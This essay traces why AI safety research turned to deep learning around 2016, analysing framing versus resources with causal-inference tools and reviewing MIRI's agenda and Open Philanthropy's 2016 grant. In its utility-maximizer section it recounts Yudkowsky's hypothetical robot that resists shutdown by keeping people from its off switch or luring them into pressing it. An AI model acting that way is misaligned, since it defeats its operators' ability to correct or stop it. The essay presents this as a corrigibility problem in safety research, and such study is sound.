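# Did Ideas or Resources Delay AI Safety's Turn to Deep Learning? How to Tell the Explanations Apart

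## What happened and what the two explanations say

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the program's outputs. Deep learning has been the dominant approach to AI since the 2010s, and today's chatbots and image generators use it. The AI safety community, which is much smaller than the field of AI, consists of the people and organizations working on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, not everyone who studies whether machine learning is reliable or fair.

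People in the AI safety community were writing about dangerous AI for more than a decade before deep learning became the dominant approach to AI. For several years afterwards, they mostly continued their mathematical and philosophical work on machines that nobody had built. Around 2016, their research began to shift towards deep learning systems, a change this report calls "the turn".

There are two main explanations for why AI safety did not turn to deep learning sooner. The first is framing, meaning that researchers chose problems based on how they pictured advanced AI and what they counted as progress on its safety. Someone who pictures an idealized rational agent will try to prove theorems about it, while someone who pictures a large trained network will want to run experiments. The second is a resource constraint, meaning that groups lacked the money, qualified staff, computing power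 or access to models to do work they would otherwise have chosen.

### From ImageNet to large language models

Much of the argument concerns one organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, it first aimed to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other early centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005. Both groups reasoned about AI with decision theory and probability. This was in keeping with AI research at large, which was then moving towards modelling systems as rational agents, as Burden et al. (2023) point out in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

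On 30 September 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3 percent of the images. The runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher. Until then, only a minority of computer vision researchers had believed that programs could learn what to look for directly from data, but within a few years this was the normal view.

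A few months later, MIRI shifted towards mathematics. After a planning exercise that ran from January to March, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on what it called "Friendly AI math research". According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it produced roughly as much public-facing technical research that year as in all earlier years combined. On 23 December 2014, MIRI published a full research agenda. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects such as decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical statement one has not yet proved) and corrigibility (how to design an agent that lets its operators correct it). MIRI later named the programme "agent foundations".

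The best-known sign of the turn came in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems they considered ready for experiments on existing machine learning systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the other three at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. They observed that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had so far "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". The following month, MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda, which was to take about half its research time (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016).

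A year later, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported a working method. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a network learned from their choices what the agent should aim for. Five thousand judgements took about five hours of human time, which would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Work on large models grew from 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. Earlier language models had mostly done the one task their makers trained them for. With GPT-3, the same network could add numbers, summarize text, answer questions and write essays if the user described the task. Several new safety organizations started in 2021, including Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. Researchers studied how people could supervise models on tasks too hard to judge directly, and tried to work out what individual parts of a network compute.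 MIRI continued to pursue a mathematical agenda.

Burden et al. date the field's modern, more experimental period from shortly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. They write that the book drew talent and funding, while deep learning showed researchers what advanced AI might look like. Their summary is sensible, but it places new money, people and ideas in the same few years, so we can't separate their effects by the order of events alone.

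### The utility-maximizer picture

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score. For each available action, an agent that maximizes utility averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. It then takes the action with the highest average.

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript of a talk at Stanford in May 2016, Yudkowsky applies this to a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. The robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, so the average score of any action is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Suppose one bucket of water brings that probability to 99 percent and a second brings it to 99.9 percent. The robot pours the second bucket and keeps pouring more while the workshop floods, because its utility function doesn't count flooding against it and the probability never quite reaches 1.

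If the programmers add an off switch as a remedy, the robot has a reason to keep people away from it, because it scores 0 if it shuts down with the cauldron half full. The programmers could give the robot a separate score for shutting down when someone presses the button. If that score is higher than the robot can expect from filling the cauldron, the robot does best by pressing the button itself or luring somebody into pressing it. If the score is lower, the robot does best by preventing the press. Yudkowsky then tries adding a constant to the shutdown score, so that the best score the robot can expect is the same whether or not someone presses the button. This also fails, because the robot then acts as if nobody will ever press the button and has no reason to keep it connected.

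A few people at a whiteboard can find these flaws without a computer, let alone a trained network. They can propose a function, look for the action that maximizes it and see what goes wrong. This is one reason mathematics looks like the right first step on this picture.

Yudkowsky uses an argument about coherence to justify discussing advanced agents in terms of utility rather than Q-learning, a standard method for training agents by reward. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxi rides that lead in a circle. An agent without such self-defeating habits behaves as if it had a utility function, even if it contains no neat function of this kind. For someone who accepts the argument, the details of current learning methods matter much less, since a sufficiently advanced system will look like a utility maximizer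 however its makers built it. Burden et al. are less sure. They note that human beings, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously maximize anything.

MIRI also thought that theory should come before application in work on general intelligence, and its favourite example was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess by searching the tree of all possible moves. No real machine could do this, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon had described what a practical program should approximate. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They conceded that application had come before theory in many fields, but argued that theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives.

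In the machine learning literature, Amodei and colleagues use an example similar to the cauldron to illustrate their five problems. Their office-cleaning robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. In both examples, the objective leaves out most of what people care about. But the research that follows is different. Amodei and colleagues suggest, for instance, training a penalty for side effects on many tasks and checking whether it carries over to new ones. So framing includes what researchers accept as progress, which matters at least as much as whether they think in terms of objectives and maximization.

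### The framing explanation

What MIRI's staff said does not fit a crude version of this explanation, in which MIRI simply failed to see deep learning coming. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records an October 2013 discussion in which Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three outside critics. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he said a safe system would need a very different architecture, with safety built in from the start.

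Yudkowsky went further. He knew of no technique for taking a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" and making it friendly afterwards, and he was not counting on anyone finding one. He also didn't trust testing, because a superintelligent system would operate in conditions that no earlier test had sampled, so its good behaviour beforehand would prove little. He worried about systems that learned how to act, and above all about systems that modified themselves. He had no great objection to a neural network that only recognized images.

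This is the strongest version of the framing explanation. If MIRI's leaders believed these things, they saw little value in experiments on the networks of 2013, whatever the cost, and would have spent a bigger budget on more mathematics.

Two of the critics at the meeting, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, did not accept the case. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up and that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Amodei was sceptical that a system with opaque, statistical perception would necessarily be dangerous. Both later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They knew the same technology as MIRI and drew a different conclusion, which looks like an effect of framing. But by 2016 Amodei was at Google Brain and Steinhardt was at Stanford, so they also had better laboratories than MIRI.

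### The resource explanation

In its strongest form, the resource explanation is that MIRI worked on mathematics because that was what a small non-profit could afford. On this account, MIRI relied on outside researchers and so chose problems they could pick up quickly. MIRI's strategy post of April 2013 gives this reading considerable support. A research workshop with four to eight participants cost about $5,000, and the institute described itself as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers. It judged good strategic and philosophical work "difficult to purchase", whereas a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, even one who didn't care about AI risk. When MIRI posted one draft result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

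Two details in the same post count against the resource explanation. MIRI said that money was not the main reason to hold off hiring. It first wanted cheap tests of how to produce such research efficiently. The alternatives it weighed against mathematics were outreach, exposition, strategy and philosophy, and did not include experiments on learning systems. If MIRI had wanted to run experiments but could not pay for them, we might expect it to have said so.

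"Resources" covers several things, and a group can run short of one while having enough of another. A group with enough money could still have been held back by a shortage of people who knew how to train neural networks, because that skill takes time to learn and companies and universities wanted the same people in the years after 2012.

A lack of computing power is a weaker explanation for the delay in the early years. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in a bedroom at his parents' house, in five to six days, on two graphics cards that had cost $500 each at release. A safety group could have bought the same equipment in 2012. But it could not have kept up with the leading systems for long, because the computation used to train them was by then doubling within months, rather than about every two years as it had for decades.

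Access to models became a separate problem later. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it at first withheld the full version, according to Timelines Wiki, so even outside researchers with money, skill and computers could not study that version. Lack of access can explain some of what happened after 2019, but not why MIRI chose mathematics in 2013.

The two explanations part company when one cause changes and the other stays put.

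| What changes | If framing held the research back | If money held it back | If staff, computing power or access held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money arrives, beliefs stay the same | More mathematicians and more theorems; little deep learning work | Deep learning experiments begin once hiring allows | Little change until the particular shortage eases; money may sit unspent |
| Beliefs change, money stays the same | Small, cheap experiments begin soon; some people retrain or move to machine learning groups | New plans appear, but few results | New plans appear, and researchers complain of the particular shortage |

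The right-hand column makes the resource explanation harder to refute than it first appears. Suppose a group receives a large grant and goes on proving theorems. That counts against a shortage of money, but the group may have looked for machine learning researchers and found none. Evidence that it never advertised for them, or that it turned them away, would help rule this out. The framing explanation becomes impossible to refute if we infer people's beliefs from the research those beliefs are supposed to explain. Testing it requires evidence of what people believed before their research changed, such as the 2013 transcript.

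### Later than what?

Anyone who says that something delayed the turn is comparing the turn's date with some other date, and people have at least three such comparisons in mind.

The turn may have come later than the technology allowed. Researchers had trained deep networks to play Atari games by 2013, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites earlier systems that learned from rewards given by people, so someone might have combined the two about four years sooner. Four years is probably an overestimate, because an experiment tends to look obvious once someone has done it. There were also reasons to think practical work was premature. Soares and Fallenstein held that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to start on aligning them in practice. Even Amodei and colleagues allow that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated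 before it can cheat its reward function dangerously, and they suggest this as a reason earlier researchers had paid such problems so little attention. If they are right, part of the apparent delay was a wait for systems interesting enough to study, which neither the safety community's framing nor its lack of resources explains.

Another complaint is that the AI safety community was later than other fields. How late it looks depends on the comparison field. It was slow compared with machine learning researchers, who already had a sizable literature on safe exploration and on what happens when a system receives data unlike its training data. Amodei and colleagues review that literature at length. The community looks less unusual beside the engineers who verify the software of physical systems. They had formally verified the entire US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, yet by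 2016 they too had done little on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often not feasible. A preference for proof over experiment may be enough to slow a field down, even without a theory of superintelligence, though one other field is thin evidence for that.

Finally, people may mean that the turn came later than was wise. This is a value judgement that depends on what one thinks safety research needs. One reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected at the time that safety and capability must develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. On that view, the years of pure theory were a loss. MIRI held that aligning deep learning systems would be very hard without a rigorous understanding of intelligence, which would make those years a sensible start. Burden et al. warn that if deep learning leads fairly directly to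 superintelligence, the mathematics will probably not be ready in time.

Some participants think the turn itself did harm. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists among the community's mistakes "alignment research" that closely resembles work on making models more capable, and says that people gave up clarity about AGI to conform to how machine learning researchers describe the world. Anyone who agrees will not want to call the earlier period a delay, but they can still ask why the research took so long to change.

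## How two causes that affect each other can be told apart

If framing delayed the turn, the AI safety community would have started on deep learning sooner had it pictured advanced AI differently. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Nobody can check it by observation, because MIRI went through 2013 only once, with the beliefs and budget it had. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, because we can observe how the same case turns out with a cause or without it, but never both.

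Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a thing would otherwise stay the same over time, as people do when they flick a switch to find out which light it controls. The other is to compare averages over many cases, preferably with the cause assigned at random. Neither works well here, because MIRI changed in more than its beliefs or finances between 2013 and 2016, and the few other groups in the field did not get their ideas or donors at random. These two explanations are also hard to separate because ideas can bring in money and money can change ideas.

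### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram consists of named factors joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that a change in A would change B even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. The outcome here is research, which we can measure as the share of a group's work on deep learning.

Two arrows represent the explanations, one from framing to research and one from resources to research. If these were the only arrows, and nothing else influenced both framing and resources, we could compare groups that differed in one but not the other.

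But framing also affects resources. A group that wants mathematics advertises for mathematicians, and donors who share its view of AI fund them. Burden et al. give an example when they remark that Bostrom's book drew talent and funding. This third arrow makes resources a mediator, a step through which framing acts. A group may have no machine learning staff in 2014 because it saw no reason to recruit any in 2013. Someone who looks only at its payroll will conclude that it was short of staff and miss that its framing caused the shortage.

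The fourth arrow runs from resources back to framing. New staff bring the standards of the field they trained in, and people tend to come round to the value of work they are able to do. MIRI's liking for problems that outside mathematicians could pick up quickly might have begun as thrift and turned into a conviction. If we draw this arrow on the same diagram as the others, we get a loop with no beginning, and the standard formulas for separating effects don't work on loops. The remedy is to give each factor a date:

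framing in period 1 → resources in period 1 → framing in period 2 → resources in period 2

Each period's framing and resources also affect that period's research, and both partly carry over into the next period. The periods have to be short enough to show whether framing or resources changed first. If a grant and a change of mind both fall in 2015, we can't tell from annual figures which led to the other.

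Holland's paper also gives a reason to doubt that framing belongs on the diagram. Holland counts as causes only things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment. A teacher's coaching can cause a student to do well in an exam, but the student's sex can't, because no experimenter could assign it. Holland finds it hard to classify the student's own decision to study, and a researcher's picture of AI is much like that decision. That picture may also be only a marker of something else. R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking might merely indicate genetic differences that led to lung cancer. In the same way, a theory-first outlook might indicate only that someone trained as a mathematician and would do mathematics whatever they believed about AI.

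Fisher's critics answered that lung cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among those who stopped. The equivalent evidence here would be people whose research changed after their views did. "The effect of framing" has a reasonably clear meaning for organizations, because a board can appoint a research director with a different picture of AI while the organization stays the same. However, a new director would also bring contacts and skills.

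### Three causes that a two-way split would misplace

A researcher in 2013 might have had plenty of money and no objection to learning systems, but ignored deep learning because they expected neural networks to stop improving well short of general intelligence. This doubt was reasonable a year after AlexNet, which had shown only that networks were good at classifying photographs. A historian who considered only framing and resources would attribute the researcher's choice to framing, because more money would not have removed the doubt. Donors might also have shared the doubt and declined to pay for graphics cards. The doubt would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both a supposed cause (the budget) and the outcome (the research).

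Doubt about scaling is better treated as a separate factor from framing, with "framing" reserved for views about what a safe system must be like and what counts as progress towards one. A broad definition of framing would include the doubt, because a picture of advanced AI includes some idea of how people will build it. But a forecast about networks ought to change as networks improve, while someone can keep believing that a safe system needs a purpose-built architecture however much they improve. Muehlhauser held that belief in 2013 even though he expected machine learning to play a large part in the easiest route to AGI, so doubt about scaling can't explain his position. The two factors can't always be separated, since someone who thinks of intelligence as ideal reasoning may doubt neural networks for that very reason. The doubt is then a mediator, and an analyst who subtracts it removes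 part of framing's effect.

Fear of speeding up AI could also be mistaken for framing. A group may think that experiments on networks are the best safety research, have the money for them, and still not run them because the results might help others build more powerful systems. From outside, it looks the same as a group that had funding but kept proving theorems because it believed in that approach. If the group runs the experiments but keeps the results private, a count of published papers will show a delay that didn't happen.

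Dismissal by mainstream researchers could look like a resource constraint. If machine learning researchers thought worries about dangerous AI were silly, students who shared those worries had a career reason to keep quiet. Safety groups would then have had few qualified applicants, and higher salaries might not have brought in many more. Dismissal could also have affected framing, if people whom machine learning researchers ignored stopped following the field's work.

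### Four invented groups

In this invented example, four groups of safety researchers differ only in their framing and their resources. The table shows the share of each group's work that concerns deep learning.

| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-first framing | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Learning-friendly framing | 20 percent | 60 percent |

In the table, the gap between the poor theory-first group and the rich learning-friendly group is 55 percentage points. How much of it we attribute to framing depends on whether we change framing or money first. If we start with the poor theory-first group and change its framing first, its share rises from 5 to 20 percent, so framing explains 15 points and money the other 40. If we change money first, the share rises from 5 to 10 percent, so money explains 5 points and framing the other 50.

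The two answers differ because of interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. Let Y(f, r) be a group's share of deep learning work, where f is 1 for a learning-friendly framing and 0 for a theory-first one, and r is 1 for a rich group and 0 for a poor one. The interaction is

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 60 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 35 points.

So framing alone produces 15 points of the gap, money alone produces 5, and the remaining 35 appear only when a group has both.

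One way to divide up those 35 points is to average each cause's contribution over the two orders. Framing then gets (15 + 50) / 2 = 32.5 points and resources get (5 + 40) / 2 = 22.5. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several players produce together. It treats the causes alike and its parts add up to 55, but with two causes it splits the interaction in half, and nothing about the groups makes half the right fraction. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways for two people to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each person's bricks. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each person built by weighing the mortar and brick.

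People who disagree about the turn may therefore be describing the same facts. Removing the learning-friendly framing from the rich group lowers its share by 50 points, or 91 percent of the gap. Removing its money instead lowers the share by 40 points, or 73 percent. Both calculations are correct, and the percentages add up to 164 because each includes the 35 points that require both causes.

The interaction is smaller if we measure effects as ratios instead of differences. A learning-friendly framing quadruples a poor group's share of work on deep learning, and money doubles a theory-first group's share. If the effects multiplied, the rich learning-friendly group would spend 40 percent of its work on deep learning. It spends 60 percent, so the interaction is 20 points, compared with the 35 we got by adding. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes how epidemiologists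 learned to distinguish a statistical interaction, which is the need for an extra term in a model, from the existence of cases in which both causes are needed. The second idea is closer to what people mean when they say that safety groups needed both new ideas and new money.

The measured effect of money also depends on which groups happen to exist. If nine groups in ten are theory-first, whatever their budgets, making a group rich raises its share by 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 points on average. If only one in ten is theory-first, the average increase is 36.5 points, even though money affects each kind of group the same way in both populations. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. So even if funding had a large effect in the 2020s, when many safety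 researchers already wanted to study networks, the same funding might not have had a large effect in 2013.

Removing one difference between groups does not necessarily make them more alike, as Lewontin notes about genes and environments. In the table, the two learning-friendly groups average 40 percent and the two theory-first groups 7.5 percent, a gap of 32.5 points. If a donor funded the poor groups as well as the rich ones, the gap would grow to 50 points.

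### When framing brings in the money

The table says nothing about how groups become rich. Suppose now that donors prefer learning-friendly groups, so that a learning-friendly framing raises a group's chance of being rich from 0.2 to 0.6. The average share of deep learning work is then

- 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent for theory-first groups, and
- 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 percent for learning-friendly groups.

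The total effect of framing is 38 points. It is smaller than 55 because some theory-first groups are rich anyway and many learning-friendly groups stay poor.

How much of this effect passes through resources? The usual method comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001. We change a group's framing but leave it with the resources it would have had under its old framing. The change in research is the natural direct effect. To calculate it, we take the effect of framing at each level of resources and weight it by how common that level is among theory-first groups:

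direct effect = 0.8 × (20 − 5) + 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 12 + 10 = 22 points.

The remaining 16 points pass through resources. They equal the rise in the chance of being rich, multiplied by what money does for a group that is already learning-friendly:

effect through resources = (0.6 − 0.2) × (60 − 20) = 16 points.

Interaction also makes this split a matter of convention. Pearl defines the indirect effect as the change from keeping a group theory-first but giving it the resources that a learning-friendly group would have had. This comes to only 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2 points, because money does little for a theory-first group. Adding the direct effect of 22 gives 24, which is 14 points short of the total. The missing 14 points are the interaction of 35 multiplied by the 0.4 rise in the chance of being rich, and they arise only when a group has both the new framing and the money that the framing attracts.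 We can count them as part of the effect through resources, which gives 22 points direct and 16 through resources, or as part of the direct effect, which gives 36 and 2. Pearl proves a general version of the first split, in which the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect of going back to a theory-first framing is −16, so the total is 22 − (−16) = 38.

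With real groups, this arithmetic would require four assumptions, which *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) takes from Pearl. Once the analyst has allowed for recorded background factors, there must be

- no remaining common cause of framing and research,
- no remaining common cause of resources and research,
- no remaining common cause of framing and resources, and
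- no link between what a group would do with a given framing and budget and the budget it would have had under the other framing.

The last assumption fails if framing changes something that then affects both money and research. For example, a learning-friendly group might hire machine learning staff, who both run its experiments and help it win grants. Even a perfect experiment couldn't test this assumption directly, because it concerns the same group in two different histories.

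The arrow from resources back to framing makes the other three arrows harder to estimate. Last year's money may influence this year's framing, money and research, so anyone comparing groups needs to know their earlier budgets as well as their current ones. They also need to measure the three other causes discussed earlier: doubt about scaling, fear of speeding up AI, and dismissal.

### Why equal budgets don't make a fair comparison

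A natural way to isolate the effect of framing is to compare groups with similar budgets. In the invented example, this gives an effect of 15 points among poor groups and 50 among rich ones. Weighting these figures by the shares of theory-first groups that are poor and rich gives a direct effect of 22 points. This is the effect framing has apart from attracting money. It understates how much difference framing made overall, because it leaves out the 16 points that came from attracting money.

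Holding funding constant can also create an association where there is no effect. In another invented case, donors fund any group that has either a learning-friendly framing or friends in a machine learning laboratory. Half of all groups have the framing and half have the friends, and the two are unrelated. Framing makes no difference to research, but having friends in a laboratory raises the share of a group's work spent on deep learning from 10 percent to 40 percent.

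If we compare only the groups with funding, the theory-first average is 40 percent, because a theory-first group can't get funding without friends in a laboratory. Only half of the funded learning-friendly groups have such friends, so their average is 25 percent. A learning-friendly framing therefore seems to reduce deep learning work by 15 points, although it has no effect. Statisticians call funding a collider here because arrows from two causes meet at it.

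An analyst who knew about the friends could compare groups that all had them and would find no difference between the framings. The analyst couldn't do the same for connections, talent or reputation that nobody recorded. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* warns that common causes of a mediator and an outcome can remain even in randomized trials, because researchers often randomize the exposure but not the mediator. So even if a lottery had given each safety group its framing, groups with equal funding might still have differed in other ways. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes within each group over time, removes the differences that stay fixed but not those that change along with the funding.

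### What caused the delay, and what would change research now

*Why ask Why?* (Gelman and Imbens, 2013) distinguishes reverse causal questions, about the causes of something that happened, from forward causal questions, about the effects of an action. "What caused this delay?" is a reverse question, and "What would change research now?" is a forward one. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill.

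Gelman and Imbens argue that a reverse question generally has no single well-defined answer, even with all the data one could want. They still think such questions are useful, because people ask them when something doesn't fit their model of the world. The turn looks late to someone who assumes that safety researchers will study whichever kind of AI is making the most progress. The next step is to ask a more exact question, such as how much deep learning work MIRI would have done in 2014 if a donor had given it an extra million dollars in 2013 to spend as it liked. This question is about the past, but Gelman and Imbens would call it a forward question because it names a specific change and asks for its effect.

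A causal claim should specify the comparison as well as the change. J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) argues that a causal statement refers to some "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make a difference. Suppose a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. Radiation may explain why he has cancer now and didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. Similarly, a lack of money might explain why MIRI ran fewer experiments than Google Brain, but not why it ran fewer than some equally poor group.

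The best action today depends on a group's current framing and resources. In the invented table, persuading the rich theory-first group to adopt a learning-friendly framing raises its share by 50 points. The poor learning-friendly group already has that framing, so persuasion adds nothing, but money raises its share by 40 points. The poor theory-first group gains 15 points from persuasion, 5 from money and 55 from both. Even if framing caused most of the historical delay, a funder would be making a mistake by paying for arguments instead of computers when most of the groups it deals with already hold the new framing.

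Pearl makes a related distinction between effects that help us explain what happened and effects that help us decide what to do. For a decision, we can ask what effect framing would have if every group were rich. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect, and it is 50 points whatever resources groups had in the past. To explain the past, we need to use the resources that groups would actually have had, which gives a natural direct effect of only 22 points.

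### When either cause would have been enough

Mackie's best-known example is a house fire that starts with a short circuit. The short circuit, flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. An overturned stove could also have started a fire. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A shortage of money could be a cause of the delay in this sense, as long as no other sufficient set of conditions was present at the time.

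A group has "turned" if at least half of its work concerns deep learning. Of the four invented groups, only the rich, learning-friendly one has turned. The poor, theory-first group's failure to turn is overdetermined, because its framing and its poverty are each enough to prevent it. Deep learning would make up only 20 percent of its work if it changed only its framing, and only 10 percent if it gained only money. A test that asks whether the group would have turned without a given obstacle therefore seems to show that neither obstacle was a cause.

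Mackie discusses a man whom two bullets from a firing squad hit in the heart at the same moment. We hesitate to say that either bullet caused his death, though the shooting obviously did. *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination* (Ennis, 2022) quotes a later version of Mackie's test, which requires a cause to be "necessary in the circumstances" for its effect. Neither bullet meets that requirement. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause doesn't settle such cases. For the turn to deep learning, it would be sensible to say that framing and a lack of resources together kept the group from turning, and that removing only one of them would not have been enough to make it turn.

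Sometimes a single earlier factor causes both obstacles. In another of Mackie's examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured and can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the missing runs or the dropped catch alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was, because it led to both. Dismissal by mainstream researchers could have been such a factor if it both kept machine learning staff away from AI safety and turned safety researchers towards theory. It would then explain the delay better than framing or resources.

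One obstacle may also have caused the delay alone, while the other would have caused it if the first had been absent. Mackie borrows a case in which Smith and Jones commit a crime that their boss would have sent others to commit if they had refused. The crime would have happened anyway, but Smith and Jones still caused it. Philosophers call this preemption, and Michael Strevens argues in *Mackie Remixed* (2007) that Mackie's account treats it best. A safety group that never wanted to train networks would never have discovered that it couldn't afford to. Its framing would be the cause of its delay, even if lack of money would have delayed it once the framing changed.

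We have to follow what happened inside a group to tell preemption from a case where both obstacles were at work. A budget for an experiment that nobody would fund, or a job advertisement that attracted no suitable applicants, would show that a lack of resources held the work back. A proposal that colleagues rejected as uninformative would point to framing. The absence of experiments from MIRI's 2013 strategy post fits the idea that framing ruled them out before cost came up, but it is weak evidence, because people also stop proposing things they know they can't afford.

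## How ideas steered money and hiring, and the reverse

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was starting to fund work on AI risk, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it doubted the value of agent foundations. It published its reasons at length, so we can trace how its judgement about research ideas affected the size of the grant.

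The foundation already leaned towards machine learning. GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, had set out the foundation's thinking a year earlier in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested research topics for this overview, including algorithms that learn human values instead of having programmers write them down, and systems that can distinguish their reliable predictions from their doubtful ones. GiveWell described MIRI's work separately, as closer to mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. It also said that very little of the attention to AI risk came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

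Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky, the three critics who had met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013, all took part in the 2016 review.

### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what one more researcher would probably contribute.

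Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty. Vadim Kosoy had drafted a paper on approximation algorithms. Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues had written one paper on assigning coherent probabilities to mathematical statements and another on learning when feedback may arrive after very long delays. The fourth result, still unpublished, was on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The fifth result, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

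Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, though it could find only one with the right background for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. MIRI wanted to keep the logical induction result confidential at the time, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

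Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. Open Philanthropy judged the five results to be roughly what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

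Some of the criticism concerned MIRI's choice of problems. The coherence paper's definition centres on sequences of formulas in which each formula implies the next, and one outside reviewer asked why anyone should care about them. The reviewer also objected that the paper did not discuss how much computation its methods would need, although its stated motivation was reasoning with limited resources.

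The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some advisers still thought a version of the research could have significant value, and the foundation called its own judgement of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative".

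The advisers were well qualified but not neutral. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had six authors, and two of them had already argued against MIRI's case in 2013. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. The outside reviewers had less at stake, but the foundation used them mainly to judge MIRI's progress, not the relevance of its agenda. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction is weak evidence of the work's quality.

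### From the review to the grant

The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected it primarily because it had reservations about agent foundations. It still gave MIRI $500,000, in part because its assessment might be wrong and few other funders were likely to support such unusual research. The advisers and decision-makers also agreed that MIRI deserved something for having described, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values. Some of the money was compensation for the time senior staff had spent on the review.

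The foundation admitted that it could have defended any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Doubts about MIRI's ideas reduced the grant, but the size of their effect is less certain, because a slightly different group in the same meeting might have reduced it by much more or much less.

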